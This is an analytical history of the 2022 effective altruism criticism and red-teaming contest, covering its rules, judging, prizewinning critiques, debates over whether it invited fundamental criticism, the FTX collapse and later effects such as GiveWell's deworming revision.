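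It published no evaluation of the challenge. In a short account in November 2022, it gave the number of participants and mentioned that some teams had posted critiques, but it did not name the winner and did not expect to write up detailed lessons soon. For its salary negotiation course, by contrast, it reported satisfaction scores and participants' confidence before and after. There is no public evidence on whether the challenge's 35 participants became better researchers or found research jobs.

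## The 2022 criticism contest

On 25 March 2022, a week after Training for Good opened applications for its challenge, Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Teperowski Monrad published *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*. They hoped to offer up to about $100,000 in prizes for work that questioned EA's ideas or organisations.

The contest's organisers mentioned Zhang's note in a footnote. They first referred readers to a post by Monrad on the need for scrutiny and one by Moorhouse on the reasons for holding a contest, then added that they "also recommend" the note. Zhang had proposed no prizes or judges, and the case for a contest came from Moorhouse's post.

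The contest also differed in purpose from Zhang's proposal, which was meant to produce better researchers and might help even a learner who found nothing wrong. The organisers wanted useful criticism, and under their rules an entrant could learn a great deal without winning anything. They thought such criticism was in short supply because checking other people's facts brings little glory. They also argued that charities need it more than companies do, because a company that makes no profit eventually fails, while a charity can keep raising money without achieving much.

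### The rules

The full rules followed on 1 June in *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022). It offered $20,000 to each winner, $5,000 to each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. It also offered a further $100,000 for work likely to change EA's course very significantly, but nobody won that prize. Anyone who referred a winning piece by an author who hadn't entered would get 5% of the prize.

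The money came from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Vaintrob worked, helped with administration.

The three organisers sat on the judging panel with ten others. One was the blogger Applied Divinity Studies, who had thought that most of the topics in the fellowship proposal were poor targets. Others worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism or at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. At least two judges would read each entry, none had a veto, and judges with a conflict of interest would recuse themselves.

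The main test was how far an entry changed a judge's mind about something important. The judges would also look for work that was critical, important, constructive, open about its reasoning, informed by existing replies, novel and focused, though an entry didn't need all of these qualities. The suggested formats included minimal-trust investigations, evaluations of organisations and collaborations between people who disagree. The format closest to Zhang's exercise was checking facts and following a chain of citations back to its source.

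Arden Koehler, posting as Ardenlk, had already questioned the word "critical" in March. Koehler gave the example of a writer who is unsure whether EA should care so much about neglectedness, meaning how little attention a problem already gets. If the writer finds that it does matter, a prize for criticism still rewards the opposite conclusion. Ryan Carey added that people commissioned to write critiques have to argue that "X is bad" whatever they find. Moorhouse mostly agreed, but pointed out that some people already had good critiques in mind and only needed to write them down. He also thought a convincing case against a key claim was more informative than a confirmation.

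The June rules therefore let an entrant check a text, report that its arguments and sources held up, and still win. This removed some, but probably not all, of the pressure to exaggerate, which would have been particularly bad for learners. Judges could count greater confidence in a claim as a change of mind, but a discovered mistake is more likely to impress them. All the prizes of $5,000 or more went to work that found fault with something or argued for a different view.

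One reader also asked for judges from outside EA, saying that outsiders were most likely to see its blind spots. Moorhouse replied that people who knew the movement well could best tell which criticisms it had underrated, and that having them on the panel showed that its main organisations were seriously taking part. Another reader pointed out that well-connected entrants could get experienced people to comment on their drafts, which would improve their essays and give them an advantage over newcomers. Zhang had hoped that criticism would reduce this kind of disadvantage.

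### The winners

The contest drew 341 entries, and the judges gave 31 of them a total of $120,000. They disqualified about 45 entries, mostly for predating the contest. The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or a little over two per entry, and some honourable mentions were based on only two votes. Winners of the larger prizes received at least four votes each, so those prizes are better evidence of what the panel valued.

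Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, won $25,000 for two entries. In one, he rebuilt the spreadsheet model that GiveWell uses to compare charities. He found some minor errors and a confusing layout, but his main complaint was that GiveWell did no uncertainty analysis. GiveWell entered a best guess for each quantity without working out how much the results would change if the guesses were wrong. His other entry explained how to do such an analysis and reported that settling moral disagreements, such as how to weigh different benefits, would affect GiveWell's results more than settling factual ones.

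Bates's critique is very close to what Zhang had in mind, because Bates checked the whole of one influential piece of work. He described himself as a relative outsider to EA, and before starting he asked on the forum whether GiveWell's models were the best target. But he wasn't a beginner at this kind of work, and he used methods from specialists in health economics. The judges weren't sure that any of GiveWell's recommendations should change as a result, and some thought he overstated the problem by calling it "extremely severe".

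Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts when transformative AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take. One of Cotra's estimates uses the computation performed by evolution as a rough upper limit. Lin objected that this works only if researchers can specify a set of possible algorithms that contains a suitable one and is small enough to search, and nobody knew how. She also questioned whether the AI designs of the time could simply be scaled up. Progress since 2022 has made that doubt less persuasive, but her objection to the upper limit concerns the logic of the estimate and doesn't depend on how those designs turned out.

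A reader complained that Lin's technical section covered only feedforward networks, a simple type of AI model, and so showed little about other designs. Lin replied that she hadn't claimed otherwise. She had wanted to rebut one argument for optimism and to show what a more rigorous argument about a design's limits would look like.

The remaining $20,000 prize went to Lukas Gloor for an essay on population ethics, which concerns choices that affect who will exist. Philosophers usually approach the subject by asking which outcomes are objectively best. Gloor started with the person making the choice, who must meet a minimal standard ("don't be a jerk") but has a lot of freedom beyond it. The essay is more an original theory than a check of anyone's work, and a learner following Zhang's instructions would not have produced it.

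Among the runners-up, Nuño Sempere examined $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform. Using a rough model, he estimated that these grants had done less good than the funder's grants for global health. An anonymous author listed failings at the Centre for Effective Altruism, including understaffing and too few evaluations of its own projects. Several judges had ties to the Centre, and the organisers reported that panelists had recused themselves where they had conflicts of interest.

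Some of the prizewinning critiques contained mistakes. A review of Animal Charity Evaluators suggested handing some of its work to an organisation that had disbanded. Another entrant added an uncertainty analysis to GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers, and a reader noticed that some of the figures came from Britain instead of poor countries.

Newcomers had mixed results. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a critique of how EA groups recruit, came from someone who had looked into EA and decided not to join. It narrowly missed a prize, although two judges singled it out for praise. A commenter on the results wrote that it had changed their mind more than any other post on community building. The judge Gavin Leech listed the Red Team Challenge's critique of Tarsney's model among the entries that could most improve EA, along with the work of Bates and Lin.

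### What one judge learned from 170 entries

Leech read about half the entries. He found dozens of new points but thought most people made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. He gave no count and removed his examples out of kindness. He thought the repetition might arise because EA ignores its critics, because the critics don't read one another, or because there are only a few natural lines of attack.

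Academics did surprisingly badly by this measure. Leech thought that nearly all their papers addressed EA as it was around 2015, before its turn to longtermism, and that some treated a 2009 work by the philosopher Peter Singer as if it were the whole movement. He also complained that many proposals would make EA more like ordinary charity. He thought the fairest of the familiar criticisms was that members act much more certain than they should be about which problems matter most.

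Repeating known criticisms is less of a problem in training than in a contest. A student who rediscovers a known flaw has still learned to find it, but the movement gains little from reading about it again. Zhang's instruction to study a single text helps reduce this repetition, since a writer who has read the target closely is unlikely to attack a version of EA that is seven years out of date.

Leech warned against judging the most fundamental criticism by its immediate effect. In his experience, it makes readers notice a problem slightly more the next time it comes up, and after about three years they have changed and forgotten why. His example was a 2012 debate between Marxists and 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. He thought 80,000 Hours had ended up closer to the Marxists' position than anybody would have believed. If he is right, judges who score essays by how much they are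 immediately persuaded will tend to underrate the most fundamental ones.

### Did the organisers want fundamental criticism?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz entered the contest with an essay called *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*. He listed 21 assumptions that he believed EA takes for granted, including utilitarianism, the importance of measuring things and the duty to be selfless. He argued that the organisers wanted criticism of the movement's tactics, and to some extent its strategy, but discouraged anyone who rejected these assumptions.

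He based this on a close reading of the rules. He asked why judges who wanted to reward essays that changed their minds would also look for seven other virtues, and compared this to a teacher marking an essay on its font and margins. He thought asking for constructive proposals was worse, because a red team's job is to find weaknesses, and people who must also propose solutions will keep quiet about problems they can't solve. He also objected that the definition of "critical" consisted mostly of assurances that entrants needn't disagree with anything.

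Those assurances answered the worry that Koehler and Carey had raised. The two saw them as protection for honest investigators, but Mowshowitz took them as a hint that the organisers would prefer to hear that everything was fine. It's hard to write a rule that avoids both complaints. Mowshowitz conceded that the literal wording didn't say this, and his evidence was mainly his own reaction to it.

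The timetable was another obstacle. In *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022*, one participant argued that excellent older criticism deserved a reward, and that people writing to the judges' schedule were more likely to share EA's basic assumptions and quibble over details. Judging by the number of entries disqualified for their date, the cutoff seems to have excluded a fair amount of existing work, though nobody has shown that this work was more fundamental than the eligible entries.

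The judges gave Mowshowitz an honourable mention. They liked his list as a starting point for discussion, but many of them disagreed with his claims about criticism, and they found the essay long, with few practical recommendations. A forum reader made the better objection that Mowshowitz had declared strong disagreement with most of the 21 assumptions without explaining why, so even a willing reader couldn't be persuaded. Mowshowitz answered that explaining every disagreement would have made the essay endless. He later called it "largely a failed experiment" that hadn't changed minds, and remarked that the small prize had in a sense proved the essay's point. But a rejection would have seemed to prove it too, so the prize is little help in judging whether he was right.

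Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022) that institutions find sweeping criticism much easier to accept than specific criticism. He wrote that psychiatrists will cheerfully agree that their profession is racist and serves capitalism. They become defensive when asked why they prescribe one form of ketamine for depression instead of another, because the question implies that they personally are failing their patients.

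Sempere's review of the criminal justice grants was Alexander's example of a specific criticism in EA. Nobody could have guessed its conclusion in advance, identifiable people stood to lose status, and the remedy was obvious. A general criticism, such as that EA is too individualistic, embarrasses no one. Alexander thought even a complete change of outlook would have to start from small anomalies, such as the error of about forty arc-seconds a century that astronomers found in Newtonian predictions of Mercury's orbit.

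This is a good argument for Zhang's exercise, which produces specific findings about a specific text, but it doesn't quite answer Mowshowitz. People can dislike specific criticism and still reward it more readily than an attack on their principles, and the contest's results fit that. Mowshowitz was also specific about the contest itself. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, Alexander quoted him as saying he went into such detail partly because people had responded to an earlier tweet by asking exactly what was wrong.

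Another critic read the summaries of the 31 winning entries and counted only four as criticism of effective altruism, in the sense of criticism that might lead a member to think less of the movement or leave. One of the four was an essay by Michael Nielsen, who coined the term "EA judo" for the habit of treating every objection as advice on how to do EA better. The count depends on a narrow definition and leaves out Sempere's review, for example, which might well make a donor think less of EA. But a judge with left-wing views also found political criticism the weakest category. This judge noted that EA's loudest opponents hadn't entered and found that understandable, because people who want the movement to disappear have no reason to help improve it.

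### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 FTX collapsed, and it emerged that the exchange had passed customers' money to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had been one of EA's largest donors, and FTX's fund had supplied the contest's prize money. A forum user asked why none of the movement's "showy self-criticism contests" had uncovered the problem.

One entry had come fairly close. In *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, Sven Rone argued that EA's dependence on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried gave it an incentive to adopt views that suited them, and that 80,000 Hours couldn't be impartial about a man who funded the movement. The essay won no prize, though one judge publicly recommended it after the results. In a comment on the results, another reader asked why nobody had examined whether Bankman-Fried's fortune came partly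 from fees on scams. The comment evidently predates the collapse, since the reader allowed that there might be "a perfectly good explanation".

A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay later wrote that the contest had done nothing to prevent the disaster, and that the judges had given the top prizes to long, tidy essays on familiar subjects while ignoring the one person who hinted at the real problem. The complaint about the judges' priorities is fair, although Rone had warned about conflicts of interest, not fraud. Professional investors with their own money at stake also missed the fraud.

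Close reading would have been a poor way to discover the fraud at FTX. Learners in Zhang's exercise check a published argument against its sources, and the evidence against FTX was in private accounts. But a critic could have established from public information that EA organisations were relying heavily on one donor in a risky industry.

One judge defended the contest, arguing that its best entries, such as those by Bates and Lin, might have been worth the cost even if its framing had missed this sort of issue. The judge also argued that people had in fact raised concerns about Bankman-Fried, but that EA lacked a good way to act on them. A more dismissive commenter had never expected a contest to reveal a movement's real problems, because clever people have usually voiced the important criticisms already and the movement has its reasons for rejecting them. The commenter thought $100,000 might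 at best buy clearer statements of criticisms that members already accept but haven't acted on.

### What changed afterwards

The clearest practical result came from a critique of GiveWell's deworming model that won a $1,000 honourable mention. Deworming treats children for parasitic worms, and the critique argued that the model didn't properly allow for the benefits fading over time. Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell and agreed that allowing for more decay would make deworming look less cost-effective. He estimated that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants, and expected the critique to affect some future decisions. The judges cautioned that the critique's method might exaggerate the decay.

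The benefit of redirecting money is only the improvement over the original grants, which presumably did some good. If GiveWell moved similar sums to programmes that were only 10% more cost-effective, the gain would be worth $200,000 to $800,000 in donations, more than the entire prize fund. One such correction could therefore pay for a contest, leaving aside the time judges spend on entries and organisations spend on replies. GiveWell thanked the entrants who had reviewed its work but warned that it might not have the staff time to answer all of them in full.

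Elizabeth van Nostrand received an honourable mention for arguing that EA encouraged people to become vegan without warning them about nutrition. Leech, who had been vegan for ten years, said she had persuaded him that the movement's message was wrong. She then obtained a grant to test people's blood for deficiencies, give them supplements and test them again. When she reported on her progress, she had results for only one vegan, who had a single deficiency, so the tests had not yet shown how common the problem was.

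Other effects are harder to trace. Sempere won another prize for a critique he had sent privately to the organisation concerned. The contest organisers encouraged him to publish it if the organisation hadn't dealt with its main points within a year. Leech announced an "EA Bug Tracker" to keep valid criticisms in view and posted a teaser for it. Before the results came out, the anonymous critic of the Centre for Effective Altruism had proposed that the largest EA organisations report what they had changed and that entrants say whether anyone had addressed their concerns. The critic wanted this done before anyone decided to run another contest.

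Other organisations offered similar prizes. GiveWell was already running its Change Our Mind Contest, which closed on 31 October 2022 and accepted eligible entries from the forum's contest. Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays on AI in 2023. One commenter on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* worried that the choice of winners made Open Philanthropy look less concerned about the danger from AI, and wanted it to state its actual views at the top. Another asked whether any essays had changed the panelists' minds, and if so how.
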